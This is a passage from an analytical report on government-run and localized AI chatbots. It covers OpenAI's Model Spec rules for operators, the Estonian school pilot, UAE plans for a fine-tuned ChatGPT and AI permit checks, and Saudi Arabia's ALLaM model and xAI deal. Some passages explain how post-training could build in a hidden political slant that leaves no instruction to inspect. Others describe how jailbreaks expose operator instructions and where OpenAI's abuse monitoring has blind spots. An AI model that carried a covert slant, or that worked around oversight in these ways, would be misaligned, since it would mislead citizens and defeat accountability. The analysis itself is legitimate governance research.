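Later revisions do not seem to have settled any of this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the *Spec* between September 2025 and August 2026, and none of the summaries mentions the red lines or localization. The December version, which was in force when OpenAI published its statement, has the same two lists as October's. The August summary covers teenagers, questions based on false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, and ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits". Those changes probably did not close the gap, though a small edit could, because so much depends on the word "first-party".

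### A question about gay rights

Take a country whose law bans promoting homosexuality. A user there asks whether gay couples should be allowed to marry, and wants to hear the best arguments on each side. OpenAI's rules allow different things depending on who runs the service:

| May the service... | Public ChatGPT | A version the government runs |
|---|---|---|
| leave out the arguments for gay marriage? | Only if the law requires it | Yes, if the operator says so |
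| leave them out without telling the user? | No | Possibly, if the operator gives no legal reason |
| argue only against gay marriage? | Not by default, though a user can ask for one side | Yes, if the operator explicitly asks for it |
| insult or demean gay people? | No | No |
| help the authorities persecute gay users? | No | No |

If no law interfered, public ChatGPT should, under OpenAI's rules, describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views, and give the strongest case for each position without choosing one. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, which the model should clearly call wrong. Its examples are genocide and slavery, and it is unclear whether a prison sentence for gay sex would count.

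Once the law applies, OpenAI has to decide whether a balanced answer about gay marriage counts as promotion. Laws of this kind can be vague, and a cautious legal department might remove more than a court would require. If OpenAI decides that it must leave out the arguments for gay marriage, each answer that omits them needs a notice. One sentence would be enough, such as "This answer leaves out arguments for same-sex marriage because national law restricts them."

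The notice is useful because users learn from it that such arguments exist and that somebody has removed them. For the same reason, a strict government might treat the notice itself as promotion. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its own rule or leave the country, and the *Spec* does not specify which.

Even under any such law, OpenAI's promise about safety-critical information would apply if the user asked about preventing HIV or escaping a violent family. This promise, too, is firm only for OpenAI's own consumer products, although OpenAI writes in its section on obeying the law that its models will still provide such information where its red lines require it.

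In a version that the government runs, the ministry could do much more than leave things out. In one of OpenAI's own examples, an operator tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, the practice of giving disadvantaged groups some preference in areas such as university admissions. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it should answer "No" and argue against it, and a neutral answer would violate OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. If the ministry gave the same instruction about gay marriage, the chatbot would argue against gay marriage with every citizen who asked.

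OpenAI could object that this was manipulation at scale, which its red lines forbid, or deception, some forms of which its usage policies prohibit. The model would be unlikely to detect the problem, because it processes one conversation at a time and a one-sided answer looks the same whether it goes to one person or a million. Somebody at OpenAI would have to review the service as a whole and decide that it had broken these rules. The ministry could reply that it was only stating official policy.

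### The pilot in Estonian schools

In February 2026, the only localized version OpenAI named was a pilot for students in Estonia. The pilot is part of AI Leap, a national programme led by the Ministry of Education and Research. The original plan was for 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers, with teacher training to begin on 1 September 2025, according to *Estonia* (2025), a notice from Eurydice, the European Commission's education network.

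The programme came close to that target for students. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot was giving nearly 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades free access to chatbots. The government hoped to expand to vocational schools and to add 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers from September 2026, according to Euronews (2025). It is unclear how much of that expansion has happened.

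The pilot was cheap by the standards of sovereign AI deals. Apolitical's *AI Leap* puts the first-year budget at €4 million, or about €170 for each student and teacher in the plan. The ministry pays half, and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia pay the rest.

The students use an app built on ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for education. A team including the ministry and university researchers tailored it to Estonian schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. OpenAI's February statement mentions local curricula and teaching approaches. *The Future Starts in This Room*, an OpenAI education newsletter, refers more specifically to prompts customized to Estonian teaching and culture. The adaptation therefore seems to be mainly written instructions rather than retraining.

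A short instruction can change how a model teaches. In another of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of solutions. If a student then tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. Ivo Visak, a former head teacher who runs the AI Leap Foundation, wants something similar for Estonia, "a pedagogically guided alternative to widely used commercial AI models". Each teacher and student decides how much to use the app.

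OpenAI's consumer promises may not cover the pilot in Estonia, even though the company presents Estonia as its main example of localization. A school system's ChatGPT Edu accounts seem to count as an organisation's subscriptions, and for those OpenAI only encourages keeping the promises.

The pilot also shows how hard it is to separate tone from substance. A curriculum selects facts, and an Estonian history course will spend far longer on the Soviet occupation than a Portuguese one. If the app follows the curriculum, it will presumably do the same. Few people would call that bias, but it changes the balance of facts students see. Another government could also argue that the app should follow its curriculum, even if that curriculum leaves out the government's own crimes.

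Estonia has protections outside the *Model Spec*. OpenAI and Google, the programme's other American supplier, had to sign data agreements with the government. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that these bar the companies from training their models on student data and require them to store the programme's data in agreed data centres. The ministry also negotiated with the French company Mistral, whose product was not ready, and remains willing to talk to any European supplier that meets its criteria. OpenAI can rewrite the *Spec* at any time, but presumably cannot change a signed agreement on its own. A government that wants OpenAI to guarantee balanced answers might do better to put that in a contract too.

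The University of Tartu is evaluating the programme with Stanford University, but it is unclear whether they have published any results. A finding that students learned more would be useful to other education ministries, but it would not show whether OpenAI's rules can restrain a government, because Estonia is a democracy with no obvious wish to break them.

### Who enforces the rules

OpenAI writes and interprets the *Model Spec* and can amend it. Anyone at the company may propose a change, and OpenAI describes those who approve the final text as "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders". Contributors include staff from global affairs, the department that published the localization statement. The public can send comments, but neither users nor host governments have a vote.

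OpenAI made one such amendment a few months into the Estonian pilot. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users aged 13 to 17, a group that includes many of the Estonian students. If the principles apply to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI changed the rules for a national school programme by editing its own document. Extra care with teenagers is easy to defend, but OpenAI could weaken a rule in the same way. Outsiders could find out because OpenAI publishes new versions of the text, but they would have to check for themselves, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* warns that the company will not write a blog post about every update.

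OpenAI also has to detect breaches itself. A model that refuses a ministry's request should not report the ministry, because OpenAI does not want its models to blow the whistle or enforce law or morality. The company relies on automated monitoring and human review, and it may inform the police if danger is imminent. Informing the police would help little if they worked for the government that was misusing the model. Monitoring also requires some access to the conversations, which a government may want to keep private.

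If OpenAI finds a breach, it can act against the customer's account. This is routine when the customer is an ordinary company, but acting against a ministry's account would shut down a public service and might end a partnership worth far more than the account.

The models do not follow the rules perfectly either. OpenAI says this is because training can lag behind changes to the *Spec*, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the document. The company reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests are OpenAI's own, and someone would have to run them with a government's instructions and filters in place to learn much about that country's version.

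OpenAI defends the *Spec* mainly on the grounds that it is public. If a model behaves oddly, people can check the text to see whether OpenAI intended it, and the company cannot change its stated rules without changing the text. OpenAI also defends the freedom it gives operators, because training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which many people outside America would resent. It defends obeying local law as a way to give everyone access to AI. For someone in a restrictive country, a censored ChatGPT that discloses the censorship may well be better than none. OpenAI also points out that people whose government runs a slanted chatbot can still use OpenAI's consumer products, though only if the government has not blocked them.

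These are reasonable arguments for having a public rulebook, but they do not show that OpenAI will enforce it against an important customer. OpenAI compares the *Spec* to a constitution supplemented by something like case law. But constitutions usually have courts independent of the government, and the *Spec* has no equivalent.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned that whoever controls the top-level rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec could direct the system towards any objective. A government that could force OpenAI to change those rules would not need the weights or the data centre to do the same.

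OpenAI's own interests may determine how strictly it enforces its rules. One of the *Spec*'s three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A scandal over a government's chatbot would damage OpenAI in every other market, which gives it a reason to enforce the red lines even when nobody can force it to. But a host government can also harm OpenAI by banning ChatGPT or prosecuting its local staff, and that risk would give the company a reason to interpret its rules in the government's favour.

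## The UAE government's own ChatGPT and AI checks on permits

OpenAI published its localization rules on 6 February 2026. The same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in Semafor on a version that would test those rules. It said OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the UAE that would accommodate the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. No such version appears to have come out by December 2026.

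The emirate of Abu Dhabi has also started using OpenAI's models to check food import applications against government rules before officials decide on them. These checks may matter more than a chatbot that defends the monarchy, though they sound less worrying, because importers can't ignore a permit decision the way people can ignore a chatbot.

### What OpenAI confirmed about the chatbot

OpenAI officials told Semafor that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. (Fine-tuning is post-training on examples chosen for a particular purpose.) Several unnamed sources said the aim was to fit the chatbot to Emirati politics and speech restrictions. One of them, who had worked on the project, said the UAE hoped it would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

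That last claim therefore rests on one anonymous source, and it concerns what the UAE hoped for, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The parties were still working out the details in February, and Albergotti wrote only that the chatbot "may" come with content restrictions.

It is also unclear whether the government's version would be an assistant for civil servants or a service that ministries offer to the public. An assistant that repeats the official line to civil servants would do limited harm, since they already hear it from their ministries. The same model in a public app could reach millions of people, although residents would still have an alternative because OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adapted only to local law.

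Neither OpenAI nor G42 seems to have announced a release. The UAE state news agency's long account of the agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November does not mention the chatbot either. G42 may have quietly deployed it within the government, or the project may have stalled.

A staff assistant would also face a strong competitor in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it had made Microsoft 365 Copilot the Abu Dhabi government's standard AI tool for office work, with 35,000 licences. That choice doesn't bind the UAE's federal government, which might still want its own ChatGPT.

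### How post-training could produce a political line

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Repeating this for every country would cost far too much, so OpenAI adapts a finished model instead, according to Albergotti. Post-training of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Staff collect or write example conversations, such as questions in Emirati Arabic with good answers.
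2. Training adjusts the model's weights so that answers like these become more probable.
3. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same question, and further training makes the model favour the kind they prefer.
4. Engineers test whether the changes have damaged anything else, such as the model's mathematics or its refusal to help with weapons.

Albergotti describes the process as adding "new layers" to the model. This may be a loose description of post-training, but it would also fit a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *BA* is the product of two much thinner tables. If *W* is 10,000 by 10,000, it contains 100 million weights. If *B* and *A* each have 16 numbers on their shorter side, they contain 320,000 in total, about 0.3% as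 many. A developer could then keep one base model and a small add-on for each country, though it is unclear whether OpenAI does this.

Adapting the model to answer in Emirati Arabic can take little new training because its pre-training data already includes samples of the dialect. A person familiar with OpenAI's technique told Semafor that subtle changes can make better use of those samples.

A political line could work similarly. The model was presumably trained on text from both the state news agency and the government's exiled critics. If reviewers consistently preferred answers that resembled the agency's text, the model's answers would come to sound more like the agency. But the critics' arguments would mostly remain in the weights, and a persistent user might still get the model to repeat them.

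Operator instructions and output filters could serve the same political purpose, but they would behave differently. Suppose a user asks why the UAE bans political parties:

| Method | What the user might get | Who can apply it | How an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions | A defence of the ban, because a hidden text tells the model to support government policy | Whoever runs the service, within minutes | A user tricks the model into repeating the text |
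| Output filter | An apology instead of an answer | Whoever runs the service, or OpenAI | Certain words reliably trigger refusals |
| Post-training | A fluent defence of the ban, with no instruction behind it | OpenAI, or a customer it allows to train the model | Somebody compares many answers with those of the global version |

Post-training also changes who is responsible for a slant in the model's answers. If the slant comes from a ministry's instruction, the model can check that instruction against OpenAI's higher-ranking rules, and OpenAI can fairly attribute the slant to the ministry. If the slant comes from training, the model has no instruction to check or disclose, and OpenAI could not plausibly blame the customer alone, because it would have carried out or allowed the training.

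The UAE would probably have to negotiate for OpenAI's direct help if it wanted a current model adapted through training and run on local machines. According to its API documentation, OpenAI offers data residency for fine-tuning only on models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and it runs neither family in the UAE.

### How the chatbot would fare under OpenAI's rules

If OpenAI offered the chatbot directly to the public, its consumer promises would rule out a strong political line. Those promises might not apply if the government ran the service, and an operator may ask the chatbot to take a point of view as long as it stays within the red-line principles.

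However, OpenAI wrote this permission for operators who give instructions. It is unclear how it applies to a viewpoint that OpenAI trains into a model at a government's request. OpenAI could argue that the government has made an operator's choice by another method, but that comparison is rather generous to OpenAI, because training leaves no written instruction behind.

Much would also depend on what the chatbot said. Praise for the government's economic record is ordinary publicity, but a chatbot that denied a dissident had been imprisoned could breach the red line on manipulation.

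Promoting a monarchy's political line would also fit badly with the "democratic values" that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* invokes, but that phrase is marketing and doesn't commit the company to anything specific.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, met Sam Altman and watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the state news agency's text:

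| Agreement | Partners | Purpose | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-Readable Government | Abu Dhabi government, OpenAI | Checking applications for permits and certificates against rules | First pilot in use, on food imports |
| Energy | ADNOC (the state oil company), Inception42, OpenAI | Connecting decisions across the company's operations, investment and trade | Signed |
| Investment | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | Analysing investments, finding opportunities and assessing risks | Signed |
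| AI adoption | Inception42, OpenAI | Bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and education across the UAE | Signed for five years |

Only the permit project was clearly in use at the time. The state news agency's text contains no prices or explanation of what would happen to these services if OpenAI or the US government withdrew a model.

*ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ADNOC will be the first energy company to use a platform called OpenAI Frontier. MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) describes the platform as a way to connect and coordinate AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A fault in the platform could affect operations at ADNOC, which produces most of the emirate's oil.

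The agreement with Inception42 may matter most for control, even though it is the least specific. Inception42 belongs to G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Inception42 will combine OpenAI's models and engineers with its own consultants to build services for large organisations, and it will often write the operator instructions for these services. A ministry or university might officially be the operator while Inception42 decided what the model was told.

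G42 already had a similar role in Abu Dhabi. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it would work with Inception, a G42 company, on AI for the government's back offices, starting with procurement and personnel. Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI for all of its government AI, but G42 is involved in much of it.

### How a permit check works

The Machine-Readable Government project began as a partnership early in 2026, a senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. The Department of Government Enablement leads it, and the emirate's food safety authority runs the first pilot. Gulf News describes only the outline. An application to import frozen chicken might go through the system like this, with an invented rule as the example:

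1. **The government translates its rules.** Suppose a regulation requires every shipment of frozen poultry to have a health certificate that the exporting country issued before the goods left. Staff break this down into conditions a computer can test: the product is frozen poultry, a certificate exists, the right authority issued it, and its date is earlier than the shipping date. They attach the number of the original article to each condition.
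2. **The importer applies.** The application includes the certificate, an invoice and shipping papers, perhaps in several languages.
3. **The model reads the documents.** It finds the dates, the product and the name of the issuing authority.
4. **The system compares these facts with the conditions.** The model might do this itself, or it might pass the facts to an ordinary program that applies the conditions in exactly the same way every time. It is unclear which method Abu Dhabi uses.
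5. **The official receives an assessment.** It might report that the certificate is dated two days after shipping and cite the article that this breaks.
6. **The official decides.** He or she can accept the assessment, reject it or ask the importer for another document.

The link to a rule is the best feature of this design because an official who doubts the assessment can read the article and check the date. Importers could do the same if the authority shared the assessment with them, but it is unclear whether it will.

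Some mistakes would still be easy to miss. The model could cite the right article but misread a smudged date. Staff could translate the regulation badly, and every later assessment would repeat their mistake with a correct-looking reference. If the model overlooked a rule, the assessment would contain no reference to check. Many rules also use words such as "adequate" or "suitable", which do not break down into simple conditions. These problems may be why Abu Dhabi has begun with routine checks and a defined set of rules.

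The official's decision is the main protection against all of this, but that protection could weaken as the system gets faster. In February 2026, a UAE official told Euronews that AI had cut the time for some government services from about a working week to less than 10 minutes, though he was talking about automation in general, including face recognition. According to the headline of Essaid's article, the OpenAI project will bring a similar change, from days to minutes. An official who receives 100 finished assessments in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and will be tempted to approve the rest if the first 50 were right.

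Abu Dhabi's broader plans make this a realistic concern. The Abu Dhabi Media Office has promoted "predictive decision processing for routine approvals" on the emirate's main app for public services. Essaid reports that the Department of Government Enablement intends to make AI agents part of the workforce. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes the AI as returning "decisions", while the official text uses the word "assessments".

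On the day of the signing, Altman said in Abu Dhabi that there was "no room for debate" about people keeping control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026). In the permit project, that control depends on how much time and authority the government gives its officials.

### Who runs the local inference service

The permit checks run on a local inference service that OpenAI calls inference residency. The company launched it in the UAE in August 2026, and only the United States and Europe have the same option. In tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, OpenAI's head of enterprise for the region said it gives customers "greater control over where AI workloads are executed", which is accurate but describes a fairly narrow kind of control.

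OpenAI runs the service and decides who may use it. API customers need additional approval to select the UAE. It is less clear who owns the machines. OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres when it began storing Emirati customers' data in the country in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. Microsoft may also host the inference service, but no company has clearly confirmed that.

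OpenAI also chooses which models run there, and the UAE has lagged behind. At launch the only option was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT, and a month later OpenAI had added the rest of the GPT-5.6 family. By then American and European customers could already run GPT-6.1 models in their own regions, while an Emirati ministry that insisted on local processing had to use an older generation.

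ChatGPT's "workspace agents" also do not work with the UAE service, so ADNOC will presumably run its agents through another product.

The guarantee applies to the step in which the model reads a question and produces an answer. Logins, request routing and some analytics may still happen abroad, and ChatGPT may also extract text from PDF and Word files there. If the permit system works the same way, an importer's certificate could be sent abroad for text extraction before a model in the UAE assesses it. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* points out that anything a customer sends to an outside app or search provider falls under that provider's terms.

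The service also makes it harder for OpenAI to enforce its rules. OpenAI normally keeps API customers' questions and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. To use the UAE region, a customer must adopt a setting that excludes this content from the abuse-monitoring logs, and then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this setting, but when the customer is a government, OpenAI is relying on that government to report its own abuses.

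OpenAI can still check some content. It scans images for child abuse regardless of the setting. For certain models, it may also notify a customer in writing that it will keep and review content that its automated systems flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It is unclear whether OpenAI would apply this to political persecution, or what would prompt it to investigate a government whose conversations it wasn't reading. Abu Dhabi may also have negotiated terms that differ from the public documentation.

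### When a state uses a model to administer law

Checking food imports raises no obvious problem under OpenAI's red lines. It should also comply with the company's usage policies, because Abu Dhabi's officials provide human review. The October 2025 version of those policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as essential government services, without such review.

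The same system could handle much more sensitive applications. If the government extended it to licences for associations and added a rule rejecting any group with political aims, the model would read each group's founding documents and cite the rule accurately. No answer would be false or one-sided, so OpenAI's promises about objectivity would be of little use. The programme as a whole might still breach the red lines against "targeted or scaled exclusion" and against eroding participation in civic processes.

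Officials could enforce such a rule without AI, but the model would make enforcement cheaper and more uniform. Uniformity usually helps because it leaves less room for bribery and favouritism, but it also removes the chance that a clerk will quietly let a harmless group through.

People also have less choice about permit checks than about a chatbot. Someone who distrusts the government's ChatGPT can use another source of information, but an importer cannot get the permit from another government. The importer may never see the operator's instructions to the model. If the ministry told the model to examine companies from a particular country more strictly, a rejected importer would receive a valid reason and a link to the rule, but would have no way of knowing that other companies were checked less strictly.

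The state effectively controls most of this process. It makes the law, supervises its translation and decides on applications. OpenAI's influence is mostly indirect. A new version of the model might interpret ambiguous documents differently, which could change the outcome of a borderline application even if the law stayed the same. API customers can delay such changes by staying on a specific version of a model until OpenAI retires it.

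OpenAI would also be easier to replace here than in the chatbot. A political line produced through post-training is stored in weights that OpenAI controls, so the UAE would lose it if it lost the model. The translated rules presumably belong to Abu Dhabi, which could use them with another company's model or an open-weight one. The replacement might read documents less accurately, but the government would keep the rules its own staff spent months translating.

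### Are models harder to control than social media?

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media was to censor. Models are somewhat unpredictable, and users can find wording that gets round their restrictions ("jailbreaking"). Open-weight models are also becoming small enough to run on a phone. Dissidents could train one to criticise the government and pass it from person to person, and no company could switch it off.

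He is probably right that no government can control every model its citizens use. But the UAE may have a more modest aim. It can set the answers of one official chatbot, and most users will never try to jailbreak it. In one respect this is easier than finding and removing posts by millions of people on social media, because a single change to the model affects everyone's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. That is plausible, but the article offers no measurements. A later section covers experiments on state influence.

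Albergotti also argues that OpenAI can do good business with people who want AI for work and don't want to ask it about politics. The November agreements support this, since they concern permits, oil and investments. But his argument about escape does not apply to permits. A dissident can get an answer to a forbidden question from a model on a phone, but an importer still needs the government to approve a shipment of chicken. Unpredictability makes a chatbot hard to censor, but it is also a defect in a permit office, where two importers with identical papers should get the same result.

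## Saudi Arabia's own model and its deal with xAI

The UAE would probably need OpenAI's help to train a current version of ChatGPT to reflect its political outlook. Saudi Arabia already has a chatbot that it can retrain without asking anyone. Humain, a state-owned company, holds the weights of an Arabic model called ALLaM 34B and runs a public chat service on it. Humain has also agreed with Elon Musk's company xAI to deploy its much stronger model, Grok, across the kingdom. By December 2026 the chatbot was more than a year old, but the national deployment of Grok had apparently not begun.

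### Who owns Humain

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, set up Humain in May 2025. On 1 November 2026, the fund and the oil company Aramco announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of Humain, leaving the fund with 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). The Saudi state also controls Aramco, so Humain still has no owner independent of the state.

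Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. Its capacity target has grown. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, gave it as 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. Two months later, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) put it at 3 gigawatts. The kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, less than a sixth of the 3-gigawatt target.

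The sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to depend less on its money, and Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. But the state is still paying for much of the expansion. Arab News reports $667 million in funding for chips, substations and grid connections from the National Infrastructure Fund, whose chairman is the economy minister.

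### ALLaM and the rules it follows

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, started the ALLaM family of models. ALLaM 34B belongs to the Saudi state, though accounts of who made it differ slightly. According to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, SDAIA introduced the models and Humain adopted this one for its chat service. Humain says a team of more than 120 specialists built the model "from the ground up", following SDAIA's earlier work (HUMAIN, 2025).

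The company trained the model on a very large collection of Arabic text, then refined it with more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators. If they wrote or compared sample answers, as is usual in this kind of training, they had a lot of influence over ALLaM's answers about religion or politics. Humain's stated aim was "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance", which Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* paraphrases as alignment with Islamic values.

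That describes a goal, and Humain doesn't appear to have published detailed content rules. It markets the service to the world's 2 billion Muslims, who disagree about a great deal. A Shia user in Iraq and a Sunni cleric in Riyadh might want different answers about early Islamic history, and users have no document showing which view Humain chose. Saudi law also restricts criticism of the state and of religion. If the chatbot avoids a question, a user can't easily tell whether the reason is theology, the law or a political decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has many gaps, but people can compare it with what ChatGPT does.

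Humain Chat, the service built on the model, opened in Saudi Arabia on 25 August 2025, on the web and on phones. The New Arab reported the launch in *Halal-GPT* (2025), a nickname for the service. Humain Chat can search the web, understand several spoken dialects and switch between Arabic and English. HUMAIN runs it entirely on its own machines in the kingdom and promises full compliance with the Saudi data protection law. Running the service locally keeps conversations away from foreign companies, but the Saudi authorities could still obtain them.

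The launch announcement also describes language models as getting smarter the more people use them, and calls on every citizen to help shape this one. A model improves from use only if someone collects users' conversations or ratings and trains on them, so Humain presumably planned to do that.

ALLaM seems to be good at Arabic. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* found that it performed well in dialects, mixed Arabic and English, reasoning and safety. The evaluation used the chat website, so the results also reflect any instructions and filters Humain had added to the model. Humain also cites a check by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On that basis, Humain calls ALLaM 34B the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world". This comparison excludes all American and Chinese models, including those that handle Arabic well.

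### What Humain and xAI agreed

HUMAIN (2025) announced the agreement with xAI on 19 November 2025, at a US–Saudi investment forum in Washington. It is a framework agreement, a type of contract that usually leaves prices and detailed duties to be settled later. The agreement has two parts.

Under the first, the companies will jointly design, build and operate a network of data centres, including a main site of more than 500 megawatts. This would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that it would use Nvidia chips. Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that Musk said at the forum that the first phase would be 50 megawatts, about a tenth of the planned capacity.

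The second part is the deployment of Grok, which Humain will build into Humain One, its platform for AI agents, for use by government, businesses and the public. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) describes the result as "a unified national AI layer" that gives "every public and private entity" advanced decision-making capabilities. Read literally, this would include every court and police station. The plan is much broader than Abu Dhabi's permit checks but also much vaguer, since neither company named any task that Grok would do for the government.

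Joint operation could give Humain a stronger position than G42 has at Stargate UAE, which G42 is building but will not run. xAI and Humain intend to train frontier models at the Saudi site as well as run them. If xAI trained a new Grok there, its most valuable weights would be in a building that a Saudi state company helped operate. xAI could reduce the risk by running only finished models at the site, or by keeping Humain's staff away from some of the machines. The companies have not explained how they would divide the work.

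### Saudi money in xAI

In February 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced that it had also invested $3 billion in its supplier, xAI, and become "a significant minority shareholder". Musk's rocket company SpaceX had acquired xAI earlier that month, so Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) notes that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in the same funding round.

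The investment probably gives Humain little direct say over Grok. Humain is now one shareholder among many in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and two of its Gulf neighbours have invested too. It could have more influence as a business partner, because it would supply xAI with a data centre and access to the Saudi government.

"We don't do passive investments," Amin has said of Humain's investment funds, according to Hancock, meaning that companies backed through a planned global fund must use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or employ people in the kingdom. These conditions concern business and jobs, and there is no public evidence that Humain has asked xAI to change what Grok tells people.

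### What is running by late 2026

Neither company seems to have announced that the 500-megawatt site has opened or that the national rollout of Grok has started. One possible sign of progress is an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia that Humain announced in October 2026. Of this, 50 megawatts is for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Musk's first phase is also 50 megawatts, but Humain did not name the customer and the match may be a coincidence.

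Humain's other projects are at different stages, and some of these figures may overlap because chips from one deal can go into a building from another:

- **AMD and Cisco.** AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has announced that its first systems at Humain are running. The next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, should start coming online in the second half of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure*.
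- **Nvidia.** The 84-megawatt expansion would use about 27,000 chips. Humain planned to start installing them in the last quarter of 2026 and to add a newer generation in 2027, as EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports.
- **Oxagon.** Humain and the Saudi company DataVolt have started building a data centre in this industrial city on the Red Sea. Humain's part is 100 megawatts, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026).
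- **Riyadh.** In October Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt site, at an estimated cost of $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

### The conditions on Humain's chips

The US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Humain on the day of the xAI announcement, and G42 received the same allowance. The department required strict security and reporting, but little is publicly known about the conditions, and Pietsch reported that the department was still "engaging" with the companies about exactly what the requirements meant. Like G42, Humain probably has to control and record who logs in.

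The allowance of 35,000 chips was small next to Humain's plans. The October expansion's 84 megawatts for 27,000 chips comes to roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts, while the 500-megawatt xAI site would need around 160,000 chips. The estimate is rough because newer chips use more power, but the xAI site alone would still need several times the allowance. It is unclear how many more chips the US has approved since.

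Saudi Arabia also lacks the export status that the UAE received in July 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock in September that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. This may explain the planned New York listing, but the large investor that joined two months later was Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, whose investment does not make Humain look more American.

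### What xAI could allow or refuse

Humain can retrain ALLaM whenever it likes. It would be an operator of Grok, able to write instructions in Humain One and put filters around the model. xAI would have to do any retraining of Grok itself or give Humain permission to do it.

OpenAI has published limits on country versions of ChatGPT, though their enforcement is uncertain. The announcements from xAI and HUMAIN contain no rules on localization or government use, so it is unclear whether Grok would follow Saudi speech law in its answers, whether it would tell users about omissions, and which ministry requests xAI would refuse. xAI's general customer terms presumably apply, but a later contract with HUMAIN could change them.

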